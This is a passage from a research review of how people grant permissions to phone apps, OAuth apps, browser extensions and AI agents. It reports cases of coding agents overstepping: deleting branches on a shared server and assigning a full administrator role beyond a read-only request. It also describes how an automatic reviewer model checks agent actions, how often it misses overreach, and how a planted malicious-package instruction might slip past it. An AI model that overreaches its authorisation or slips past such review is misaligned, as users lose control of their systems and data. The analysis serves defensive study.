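The 17% is the share of apps whose code made such an expansion possible, and it doesn't measure how many users had granted the first permission. The collection of apps also goes back to 2013 and includes some from outside Google's store. Google says it groups permissions to avoid prompt fatigue. Akanji and colleagues tested an app that notifies the user of each silent addition. It reported 23 additions on one phone over 96 days, or about one every four days, so telling users about these changes need not overwhelm them.

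### From apps to agents

The Android evidence suggests that people don't grant every request automatically. When they could refuse individual permissions, they refused about one in six, and when they could grant less access, most did. But they made these decisions infrequently, with participants averaging 21 in 30 days in the study by Cao and colleagues and about 17 in six weeks in the study by Bonné and colleagues. An agent can request that many approvals in an afternoon, and these studies don't show that people would stay selective at that rate.

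Users also had a fairly clear idea of what an app was for. An app's purpose is mostly fixed, and the permissions in the study by Cao and colleagues fell into 11 groups, so a request for contacts from a flashlight app stands out. The access an agent needs changes with every instruction. Someone who asks it to plan a family trip could reasonably expect it to need their mail, calendar, contacts and payment details, so they can't use surprise to tell necessary requests from excessive ones. Surprise should be a better guide for a narrow task such as listing unpaid invoices, where an assistant has no obvious reason to ask for permission to send mail.

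Context-aware prediction has the same problem. The phone model learned from combinations of app, data and visibility that recurred constantly, and 12 answers were enough to tune it. An agent's actions vary in recipient, content and amount, so a user's past answers may not help much to predict whether they would allow the next action. Visibility is also a weaker clue, because people often use agents so that they don't have to watch.

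Two lessons should carry over to agents more easily. First, people misjudge how long a phone permission lasts, and there is no reason to think they would judge an agent's refresh token or allow-rule any better. Second, offering a narrower option on the same screen can lead people to grant less access even when they give it little thought, provided the task still works. Refusing location access on a phone usually disables one feature, but an agent that lacks one scope may be unable to finish its task.

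Automatic expiry for agents would have to time each permission separately. Android withdraws permissions when a whole app goes unused, and someone who talks to an assistant every day would never trigger that rule, even if the assistant had last needed their contacts a year ago.

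## What do people accept at OAuth screens and extension installs?

OAuth consent screens and browser extension install dialogs both ask for access, usually once, before the user has seen the software do anything. Android's old install-time permission list worked the same way, and few people looked at it. A single OAuth grant or extension permission can reach further than most phone permissions, because it may cover years of mail or every page a person opens.

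### What Google users had granted

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared what people remembered granting with what their accounts showed. In spring 2021 they surveyed 432 people online, and 214 of them returned for a second survey. Those 214 installed a browser extension that read Google's list of the apps with access to their account, so the researchers could ask about access they had actually granted.

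In the first survey, 52% recalled giving an outside app access to their Google account, beyond just using Google to sign in. Of those who answered "no" or "unsure", 95 also took the second survey, and 52 of those 95 had in fact granted such access.

Two thirds of the returning participants had at least one connected app. They had six on average (median three), and the grants had lasted 285 days on average (median 142). The researchers showed each of them up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third could not recall authorizing at least one of these apps, and 49% saw at least one that they had not known could access data in their account.

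Of the 455 different apps, 36% had one permission and 56% had two or fewer, although a health app had 19. This suggests that grants don't typically cover everything a user can do, but the evidence is weak because a single permission can cover a whole mailbox.

Of the six most common permissions, people worried most about the one to see their "personal info", which left 39% at least moderately concerned. For each of the other five, more than 70% were slightly concerned or not concerned at all, even though one of them lets an app read, send and permanently delete all of a person's Gmail. That permission allows more damage, but people may have been judging whether the app needed the access. A mail app needs access to mail, and participants rated the Gmail permission the most necessary of the six and the personal-info permission the least.

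Balash and colleagues also suggest that people transfer their trust in Google to the apps that connect to it. One participant wrote that an app "must be okay since it partnered with Google", though a consent screen implies no partnership. The evidence for this is thin, since only eleven open-ended answers mentioned it.

Among participants with connected apps, 83% agreed that they considered an app's security before granting access. But in the first survey, when asked to describe what they had considered, 31 people said they had considered nothing, and one explained, "It was a pop up so I didn't consider it much at all."

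After looking at their own list, 43% of participants with connected apps wanted to remove at least one of the apps they were shown, 61% thought at least one permission was unnecessary, and 52% wanted to change which parts of their account an app could reach. Google's page let them remove an app but not revoke individual permissions. The odds of wanting to remove an app were about six times as high if the participant had not used it in the past month. Some participants had deleted an app from their phone and assumed that this also ended its access to their Google account.

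These were intentions that the survey had just prompted, and 80% of the people with apps rarely or never reviewed the list. Over half of all participants said they would want apps to seek approval every time they accessed the account, which would produce the stream of prompts that people stop reading. Reapproving each app once a year, the interval that 59% preferred, would take far less attention. The study also can't show how often people refuse access, because it began with grants they had made and not withdrawn.

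### From one answer to several

When Balash and colleagues ran their surveys, many apps still gave users an all-or-nothing choice. Three years earlier, Google had announced that users would see each permission in its own dialog and could grant or deny it individually (Dawes, 2018, *More granular Google Account permissions with Google OAuth and APIs*). Google began showing one screen per scope in mid-2019, and in July 2021 it combined these into a single screen where users could still choose which scopes to grant (Rana and Azad, 2021).

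In September 2021, Balash and colleagues found that Dropbox, Zoom and the most popular apps in Google's Workspace Marketplace still did not let users grant permissions individually. A likely reason is that Google had turned this option on only for developer projects created since 2019, according to its *Consent unbundling in Ads APIs* (2025).

Google has since moved older software to the new screen in stages. According to CloudSponge's *Google's Granular Controls*, Google emailed developers that the switch would start on June 17, 2024, and apps that use its advertising interfaces followed from May 2025. For Apps Script, a system for writing programs that automate Google's office products, Google (2025) began in January with scripts that people run from the editor. In May it gave existing add-ons that run on developers' own servers until December 1, 2025 to support individual choices. In August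 it told developers of add-ons for its document editors to prepare, and in November it announced the new screen for published web apps and Workspace add-ons built with Apps Script. From January 20, 2026, Google (2026) extended the screen to every Chat app that uses Apps Script.

Google said in each of these announcements that the screen applies only to new grants. An app that received all the access it requested in 2020 therefore still has that access, unless the grant has expired or the user has revoked it. The 2025 change for add-ons also did not cover add-ons that a company's administrator installs for staff, and Google exempts apps that an organization has marked as trusted.

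Google sometimes lets users limit a grant to a one-time copy of their data, or to 30 or 180 days of access. Company settings can also shorten a grant. *Consent screens and the impact of administrative controls* (2024) explains that when a company limits how long its staff stay signed in to Google's cloud services, desktop programs lose their consent at the end of the session, while web apps keep theirs.

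Individual checkboxes let users accept one scope and refuse another, but they don't narrow a scope that is too broad. An app that requests calendar access and full control of Gmail now gets two boxes. The Gmail box still reads "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail", so a user can't let the app read mail without also letting it delete mail. The wording can also frighten people. In *When connecting Outlook to Gmail get 'Select what Microsoft apps & services*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Mac_147 (2026) asked for confirmation that ticking the box would not delete all their email.

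### Empty boxes and "Select all"

Google now leaves the permission boxes on its consent screen unticked by default. CloudSponge, which makes a tool for importing contacts, noticed the change when it began receiving empty address books. Users had asked to import their contacts but pressed the approval button without ticking the boxes that would allow it. By the company's count, only about 33.5% ticked them. Terra's *Can provider permissions be auto-selected on consent?* confirms that developers of health apps can no longer select all the boxes in advance, because Google stopped allowing it for privacy reasons.

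CloudSponge's figure seems to be the only public measurement of partial consent, and Google has not published one. The figure comes from a single company that gave no sample size, and it may not hold now that Google's screen offers a "Select all" option. It is also weak evidence of what users wanted to withhold, since they had just asked for the import and probably overlooked most of the boxes they left empty.

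Careless users don't always grant too much access. People who don't read a permission screen grant whatever its default gives them, which is every requested scope on an all-or-nothing screen but almost nothing on a screen of unchecked boxes. Neither result is least privilege. About two thirds of CloudSponge's users granted too little access for the task they had just started, and the task failed.

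Software companies have responded by getting the boxes ticked. CloudSponge sends users back to Google to answer for one missing scope at a time, so that in the worst case they see three consent requests. Other companies rely on instructions:

- Leave Me Alone's *How to connect a Gmail account* has users review the permissions and tick "select all".
- In ReportGarden's *Important Update April 2025* (2025), the company asked customers to grant full permissions when they link an account.
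- Growably's *Google connection* (2025) recommends selecting every scope, though the product also lists any missing scopes and the features they affect.
- In ThunderSweep's *Setup Guide*, the maker of an extension that scans Gmail tells users in capital letters to check all four boxes. The step before that is to click past Google's warning that it hasn't verified the app.

This advice is harmless if the app requested only what the task needs, but users can't tell from the instruction whether it did, and those who follow it get no benefit from the separate boxes. The companies also have a practical motive. Apptoto, a scheduling service, has to show customers how to spot a connected account that won't synchronize because it lacks the necessary access, and Growably expected its warnings to reduce support requests.

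When a user grants only some of the requested scopes, Google tells developers to turn off the features that depend on the refused ones, and to ask again only when the user clearly tries to use one of those features. Google's Apps Script tools make this possible, but they also include a command that stops a script and prompts the user unless they have granted every scope. Google says that in some Chat apps, the follow-up request always covers all the scopes, not just the missing ones.

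Google also prefers that apps request one scope at a time, when a feature needs it, which developers call incremental authorization. In the draft standard *OAuth 2.0 Incremental Authorization*, Denniss (2020) argues that requesting every scope an app might ever need can lead to overly broad grants. Rana and Azad add that developers have a commercial reason to use smaller requests, because more users consent when a request covers a single scope and takes one tap.

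The method works badly when one task requires several scopes. CloudSponge's users want to search all their contacts, but Google has one scope for the contacts they saved and another for those it collected automatically from their email. The second request looks to users like a repeat of the first.

### AI assistants that require every box

ChatGPT connects to Google's apps only if the user grants every permission it requests. According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, a user who leaves a box empty gets a message saying so and has to go back and choose "Select all". Users can choose to connect fewer Google apps, such as a calendar but not Gmail, but if they connect Gmail, they can't refuse any of the permissions ChatGPT requests for it.

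Notebookcheck reports that the permissions ChatGPT requests include the scope for reading, composing and sending mail, which excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. Someone who only wanted a list of unpaid invoices would also have to let ChatGPT send mail. Google's screen lets users withhold individual scopes, but the app's own rule makes the choice all-or-nothing again.

ChatGPT's Google Drive sync is just as strict. According to OpenAI's *Google Drive app with sync*, setup fails unless the user ticks the box that lets ChatGPT see and download all their Drive files. ChatGPT's own settings control when it may read from a connected account or act in it, but OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* states that these settings do not change the permissions the provider has granted.

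One of Anthropic's connectors for organizations offers no choice of scopes. Anthropic says an administrator can instead limit it by connecting a dedicated Google account, which has no access until someone shares particular folders or calendars with it. This can be much narrower than a scope, because Claude can reach only what has been shared with the account, however broad the scope is. It takes more work and suits a company with shared folders better than a person with one mailbox.

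### Cloudflare's optional scopes

In April 2026, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, announced in *Improved OAuth experience for consent and management* (2026) that users could now choose which of their accounts an app may reach. In August, it began letting them decline some of the scopes an app requests.

*From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent* (Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez) gives AI agents as a main reason for the August change. Agents often reach services through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, a program that offers them tools under a common standard. Such a server may request broad permissions because an agent could in theory use any of them, but most users wouldn't want an agent to have them all. Before the change, users had to accept or refuse the whole request unless the developer built a separate selection screen.

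Developers can now mark individual scopes as optional. In an example from Vargas and colleagues, an app requests four scopes: reading the user's details, changing the user's programs, changing stored data, and reading information about the user's websites. The developer marks the last two as optional, so a user can decline either or both but must accept the first two to use the app. Cloudflare then issues a token for only the scopes the user accepted.

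Cloudflare's default is the reverse of Google's, so a user who changes nothing grants everything the app requested. If the developer marks no scopes as optional, users still see the old screen. Cloudflare uses optional scopes for Wrangler, its command-line tool, and for its own MCP server, where users click "Edit Permissions" to see the choices.

| Consent screen | What a user grants by changing nothing and accepting | How to grant less |
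|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | Every scope requested | Refuse the app |
| Google, separate boxes | None of the scopes that have a box | Tick only some boxes |
| Google, when connecting ChatGPT | Too little, so ChatGPT asks again for everything | Connect fewer Google apps |
| Cloudflare, optional scopes | Every scope requested | Deselect the optional ones |

InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* notes that GitHub's rules already allowed users to grant less than an app requested. Cloudflare's addition lets developers decide which scopes users may decline. Developers can use it to keep the access their app needs to work, but they can also make every scope compulsory. For agents, InfoQ suggests requiring read access and leaving write access optional, so that an agent could inspect a customer's programs but change them only with the customer's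 permission.

Cloudflare counted more than a million authorizations between June and the August launch, but it has not published how many users narrow a request now that they can. Few may do so where they must click a button to see the option, since extra clicks strongly shifted people's choices in the cookie experiment.

### Extensions that can read every website

A browser extension is a program that adds functions to a browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. In Chrome, the developer lists the permissions the extension requires in a file called the manifest. Before installation, Chrome shows warnings based on that list, and the user either accepts all the permissions or cancels the installation.

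The broadest common warning is that an extension can read and change all your data on all websites. An extension with this permission can read a bank's page while the user is signed in, change what the page shows, and fill in or submit its forms. The permission covers nearly everything a person does on the web. Some extensions need it, such as ad blockers, which have to work on any page the user opens.

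Chrome lets extension developers make a permission optional and request it later, when the user turns on a feature that needs it. GMass, which makes software for Gmail, prefers this to Google's OAuth screens because the user decides only on the new permission and the extension keeps the earlier ones. An extension can also use the activeTab permission, which gives it access to the current page only when the user invokes the extension, for instance by clicking its icon. That access ends when the user closes the tab or goes to a different site, and Chrome shows no installation warning for activeTab.

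Chrome has a menu that lets users restrict an installed extension's access to chosen sites or to when they click on it. This suits a tool that summarizes an article on demand, but it would make an ad blocker nearly useless. Users also have to know that the menu exists and find it.

Developers have reasons to request more access than the first version of an extension needs. If an update adds a permission that carries a new warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, and some users never will. An extension that already has access to all websites can add many other permissions without triggering a new warning.

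In *The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (2011), Felt, Greenwood and Wagner examined 1,000 Chrome extensions and found that only 14 requested the most dangerous privileges, which would have let them run programs on the user's computer with few restrictions. Firefox extensions had that power by default at the time. They concluded that permissions can improve security when developers have to declare them in advance. That benefit doesn't depend on users reading warnings, because an attacker who takes over a flawed extension gets only the access its developer declared. The researchers were less confident that the warnings were effective, since users saw requests for dangerous permissions so often.

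The low figure of 14 refers to access to the computer, so it doesn't show that extensions had narrow access to web data. People also keep more of what they want to protect in the browser than they did in 2011, so an extension confined to web pages can now do more harm.

You can't tell from installation figures how carefully people read these warnings, because the figures leave out everyone who cancelled. In the scanner study by Jenkins and colleagues, the closest experimental evidence, even people trained to recognize malicious extension permissions made many more mistakes when a warning interrupted them. People who install an extension in the middle of other work usually haven't had that training.

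### Browser agents that run as extensions

An agent can also run as an extension in the user's browser. It has to read, click and type on whichever site a task leads to, so its developer has more reason than most extension developers to request access to all websites at installation. The user grants that access before giving the agent any task, and the extension then works with the user's signed-in sessions.

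Anthropic added a further set of permissions inside its Chrome extension for Claude, which it launched in August 2025. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, users could grant or revoke Claude's access to particular websites, for example allowing it on a shopping site but not on their bank's, and Claude would ask before high-risk actions such as making a purchase.

Site permissions of this kind are only as reliable as the extension that applies them. If Chrome has granted the extension access to every website, Chrome will not stop it from opening the bank's page after a fault or a successful attack. If the user restricts the extension in Chrome's own menu, the browser enforces the limit, but the user is interrupted whenever a task leads to a site that isn't on the list. Either way, the user can only allow or block a whole website, as with a separate browser profile.

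## How do programmers answer coding agents' permission prompts?

A coding agent, which writes programs and runs commands on a programmer's computer, can ask for permission far more often than a phone app. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use such agents at work. One complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Most of the usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It does much of its work through the shell, the text interface for giving commands to an operating system. In Manual mode, the agent can read the project's files freely but needs the programmer's approval for most actions that change files, run commands or reach the internet. The prompt shows the command and a short description, such as "Run the test suite". The programmer can accept the command, refuse it, or accept it and turn off prompts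 for similar ones. An accepted command runs with the programmer's own access to the computer, unless they have set up a sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent. A coding agent therefore has ambient authority, like an agent in a logged-in browser, and the programmer's approval is often the only check on what it does.

### Approved commands and rejected plans

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published around the feature's launch in March 2026. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Fatigue may have contributed to the rise, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, and by August some users were letting a model handle their approvals and no longer saw most prompts.

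Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so Anthropic compares it with how users respond to plans. Claude Code can write a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything, and users reject 39% of these plans.

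Rejected plans show that users don't click yes to everything, but they are weak evidence about security. The refusal option under a plan reads "No, keep planning", and the user can then tell Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a better draft. Users also have more reasons to reject a plan for a new feature than a command that runs the tests, which is nearly always fine.

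Other evidence also suggests that programmers mainly watch for bad work. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

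### What programmers say about their own care

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, and 107 people answered its questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

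About three quarters of respondents also said they checked more carefully when the agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to ration attention if programmers can tell which requests are dangerous.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for using the internet or connected tools (36%). Developers who closely checked most or all of the code an agent wrote were not clearly more careful about its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Checking the code afterwards doesn't make up for a careless approval,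 because a command can leak a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could affect both how many problems they heard about and how quickly they approved actions. Developers who gave their agents more independence also approved more without close review, so they weren't compensating for the extra freedom by checking more carefully.

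Both surveys used volunteers and relied on what people said about themselves, so the true figures may be worse.

### Turning the prompts off

Programmers who tire of prompts can write allow-rules to skip them. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands as of June 2026. It says 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. It does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had created a rule. Nearly half of active users had given up prompts for almost any command if the shares are of all active users, and nearly a quarter had if they are only of those with a rule.

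A rule that allows an interpreter such as Python permits more than it appears to. Suppose Claude keeps asking to run `python add_invoices.py`, a short script that adds up some totals, and the user gets tired of approving it and creates the rule `python *`, in which the asterisk stands for any text. Python runs whatever code it receives, including code from a file the agent has just written or from the command itself. That code can delete the user's home folder, upload saved passwords or start any other program on the computer, all without a prompt. A second rule that blocks `rm`, the usual delete command, wouldn't help. Anthropic explains that Claude Code compares its rules with the text of a command, and this command begins with `python`.

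| Allow-rule | What runs without a prompt | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | One exact command | Whatever the project's test script does |
| `npm run *` | Any script named in the project's settings | Whatever those scripts do, including any the agent has changed |
| `python *` | Any Python program | Nearly anything the user can do on the computer |
| `*` | Any shell command | Anything the user can do on the computer |

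Narrow rules are awkward to write, which may be one reason people end up with broad ones. Anthropic's documentation describes a rule meant to allow downloads only from GitHub. The rule fails to match if the command puts an option before the address, so the user would see the prompt again. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 56.1% wanted finer control over permissions or resources, so many users may be writing broader rules than they would like.

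The "don't ask again" option on a prompt produces narrower rules. It shows the rule it will save, such as `npm test *`, which applies to every later session in the same project. In June, 62% of users had at some point clicked this option for a shell command or used bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes both people who once turned off prompts for a test command and people who always work without prompts.

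A clearer figure is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Anthropic advises using this mode only in isolated environments, where the agent can't reach anything important, but doesn't report how many of these sessions ran in one. In the rest, the agent could do anything the user could do on the computer, with almost no safeguards. This fits the strong form of the claim that users end up granting full access instead of narrow access. None of the Android or OAuth evidence fits it as closely, perhaps because those users didn't have to answer a prompt every few seconds.

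### The planted command

Anthropic also had a research vendor test whether people would approve dangerous commands. The vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

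Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then ran the same commands through its automatic review, which blocked 937 of them (89%). The review blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the review had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than the review alone.

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Permission fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the two groups, because each tester saw only one planted command. People who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would explain little of the overall result, since about 83% of testers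 would still have approved the command if everyone had refused it as often as the early group.

The 13.6% may not hold for programmers at work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and Herley's reasoning suggests that someone with nothing to lose has little reason to read the prompts. They may also have assumed that the vendor would not let them do real damage. Vance and colleagues used a quiz to check that their participants could recognize the danger, but Anthropic doesn't mention a similar check.

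Other features of the test should have made the testers do better than people at work. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Real mistakes by agents can be much harder to spot. In one incident from Anthropic's log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old versions of a project), and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server when the user may have meant only the local ones. These differences probably don't cancel out exactly, but the result would have to be wrong by a very large margin for manual approval to look like a reliable safeguard.

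Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the result in the announcement that automatic review would become the default, where it also promoted the longer unattended sessions that the change allows. Anthropic decided how to run the comparison and didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. A catch rate means little without the rate of false alarms, because a reviewer who blocks everything catches every danger. Automatic review had a low false-alarm rate in the March evaluation, when it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff.

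### A game in which players expect threats

Scale X's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* describes a public browser game in which players have one minute to approve or refuse an imaginary agent's commands, separating the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analyzed 409,000 decisions from about 40,000 plays. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one in three of those threats.

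Players thus caught about two thirds of the threats, while Anthropic's testers caught about one seventh. The two groups saw different commands, and people who play such a game for fun may know more about security than most. But the players also knew what to look for, and one in three of the commands they saw was a threat. The testers had no warning and saw only one threat in a whole session. At least part of the gap therefore probably comes from expectation rather than knowledge, and programmers at work are in a position much more like the testers'.

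Because players expected threats, they also refused safe requests, including 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output, which programmers routinely clear and recreate. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. An agent wouldn't be very useful if its user refused that much ordinary work.

How often players missed a threat depended on how dangerous it looked:

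| Type of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious destruction | Deleting everything on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Installing a package with a misspelled name | 33.4% |
| Going outside the task | Reading a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

The last row matters most for least privilege, because reading a password file the task doesn't need is a simple case of overreach. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. The two groups are different, but the contrast suggests that people may have a firm rule and still not notice when a command breaks it.

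Players did worst on `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. The command runs the project's "analyze" script, which in the game sent data to an outside server. The script's text was on the screen just above the prompt, but the command itself looked harmless, so even someone who reads prompts carefully can miss this kind of threat.

Wauters also found that players improved over the first few commands, then missed more threats toward the end of a session. A minute is very little time for fatigue to develop, and Wauters points out that players may have rushed as time ran out.

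### Automatic review becomes the default

Anthropic's version of automatic review is called auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on March 24 as a preview for some customers, and it became generally available on July 10. It handles a proposed action in roughly this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules first, but sets aside the broadest allow-rules, including `python *` and rules for any shell command. Narrow ones such as `npm test` still apply.
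2. Most actions that only read, and most edits to files in the project folder, go ahead without review.
3. A second model judges nearly everything else. It sees the user's messages and most of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
4. If the second model blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the ordinary prompts return.

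For a user with a broad allow-rule, switching to auto mode adds back a check that the rule had removed. Claude Code suspends the rule in auto mode and restores it when the user leaves. Automatic review doesn't reduce what the agent could do on the computer, and a wrong approval by the reviewing model can do as much damage as a careless approval by the user.

It is harder for the reviewing model to determine whether the user authorized an action than to recognize that the action is dangerous. In March, Anthropic tested the model on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized. Anthropic wrote that switching to the model was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.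 In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found higher miss rates in an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous requests.

By August, Anthropic was reporting that automatic review matched or beat manual approval on every measure it had tested. One comparison used real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. But users had chosen their own mode, and the two groups may have used Claude for different work. Because the percentages cover only flagged sessions, the comparison would also be misleading if the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

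On August 7, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. On October 22, it said auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week, and that it would email the administrators of large organizations before changing their default. Anthropic says auto mode is the default for interactive sessions on every plan in current versions of Claude Code. Users who had chosen another mode keep it, though Claude Code may offer once to switch them. Organizations can turn auto mode off.

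A new user who keeps the default settings will now see few of the prompts that earlier users approved 97% of the time. The user's messages to the agent matter more, because the reviewing model checks them for permission. According to Anthropic's documentation, "you can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a project) is not enough to clear a block, and the user has to name the branch. Such an approval normally covers one action, which is narrower than most allow-rules. It requires the user to think about a specific action, but only after the model has blocked something.

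Automatic review has sometimes enforced least privilege. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The reviewing model blocked the assignment because the role went beyond the request. A tired user could easily have approved it, since the task did require assigning a role.

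Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but notes that it missed 11% of the planted commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Willison doubts that automatic review could stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to install a malicious package before running the tests, because the command would look like ordinary work. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

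## How do non-programmers set limits for AI assistants?

A coding agent mostly asks to run commands, while an assistant that handles someone's mail, travel and shopping asks about things its user knows well, such as a passport number or a $35 taxi. People without technical training might therefore judge its requests better than programmers judge commands. They may also be able to set limits in advance. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, for example, lets users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". They also reviewed 21 permission systems proposed by researchers and found that 12 try to reduce what users have to specify, some by letting them write rules in ordinary language and others by predicting what they would want.

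Two experiments tested how people use such choices. In one, participants said which personal data an assistant could share. The other compared rules set in advance with approvals given as the assistant worked.

### Deciding what an assistant may share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States and discarded two invalid responses. (Their study is separate from the developer survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues.) Participants imagined training a near-future personal assistant. They picked the tools and data it would need for some sample requests, then answered 20 questions about what it could share. The options for each piece of data were "Yes, always share", "Yes, but ask me next time", "No, but ask me next time" and "No, never share".

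In five of the 20 questions, the researchers included data that the task did not need. They had listed beforehand what each of 21 tools required, and treated that list as the right answer. They also made participants wary by opening the study with questions about privacy and by warning them, with every permission question, that the assistant or its tools might collect too much.

Over-granting was still much more common than under-granting. Only 3% of participants never over-granted, and 90% over-granted on at least 15.4% of requests. That 15.4% is probably a share of the requests for unneeded data. If it were a share of all requests, at most 10% of participants could have answered appropriately at least 90% of the time, but Wu and colleagues report that 18.7% did. No participant answered every request appropriately.

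Because participants had picked the data they thought each task needed, the researchers could compare those beliefs with what people then shared.

| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often participants shared it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

Much of the over-granting came from mistakes about what the task required. When participants believed unneeded data was needed, they shared it about 78% of the time. Reading the request more carefully wouldn't have helped them much, because they had misjudged the task. Wu and colleagues conclude that many users believe the assistant even when it is wrong, but these participants had made the same mistake themselves when they picked the data.

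The last row shows a different problem. Participants shared 38% of the unneeded data that they had not thought necessary. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the specific request. That would also explain why, among the data they had not picked as necessary, they shared needed data much more often than unneeded data. But some people evidently agree to requests without seeing a reason for them.

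These percentages count every piece of data equally. Participants over-granted the name of a workspace (a team's area in a chat program) 88.9% of the time, but a leaked workspace name would rarely do much harm. They were far more careful with sensitive data, refusing to share a child's name 65.1% of the time and passport information 54.0% of the time, even though tasks often need such details. Weighting the percentages by possible harm would make the over-granting look less serious.

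The assistant was imaginary, so sharing data didn't complete any real task or expose anyone to a leak. Participants earned a flat $4.20 for about 18 minutes, which gave them little reason to think carefully about their choices, though the warnings probably encouraged more care. The study is therefore good evidence that people misjudge what access a task needs, but it gives a less reliable estimate of how often they would grant too much access to their own data.

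### When people choose "always share"

Most participants were willing to give the assistant some standing permission. Wu and colleagues report both 95.1% and 82.8% as the share who chose "always share" at least once. The lower figure is almost certainly correct, because they also report that 17.2% never chose it. The higher figure probably counts everyone who chose either "always share" or "never share" at least once.

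For data the task needed, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time. The rate for "always share" ranged from 22.2% in finance to 55.6% in entertainment. Even within travel, participants chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which in this study held documents such as passport scans and visas.

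Participants mostly expressed caution by giving one-time permission, which let them decide again later. With the banking tool, they gave standing permission ("always share") for 24.8% of requests and one-time permission for 50.6%, so the assistant got the data about three quarters of the time. People who said they worried about privacy in finance were no less likely than others to choose "always share" for the banking tool. Those who said they worried about privacy in travel were much less likely to choose it for travel data (20.3%, compared with 36.0% for everyone).

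Participants answered differently when the assistant requested data it didn't need. The share who chose "never share" at least once was 68.0% on the fifteen questions without such data and 78.8% on the five questions with it, even though five questions gave them fewer chances to choose that answer. The share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% to 74.4%, but this drop is harder to interpret because the smaller number of questions could also have lowered it.

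### Predicting a user's choices

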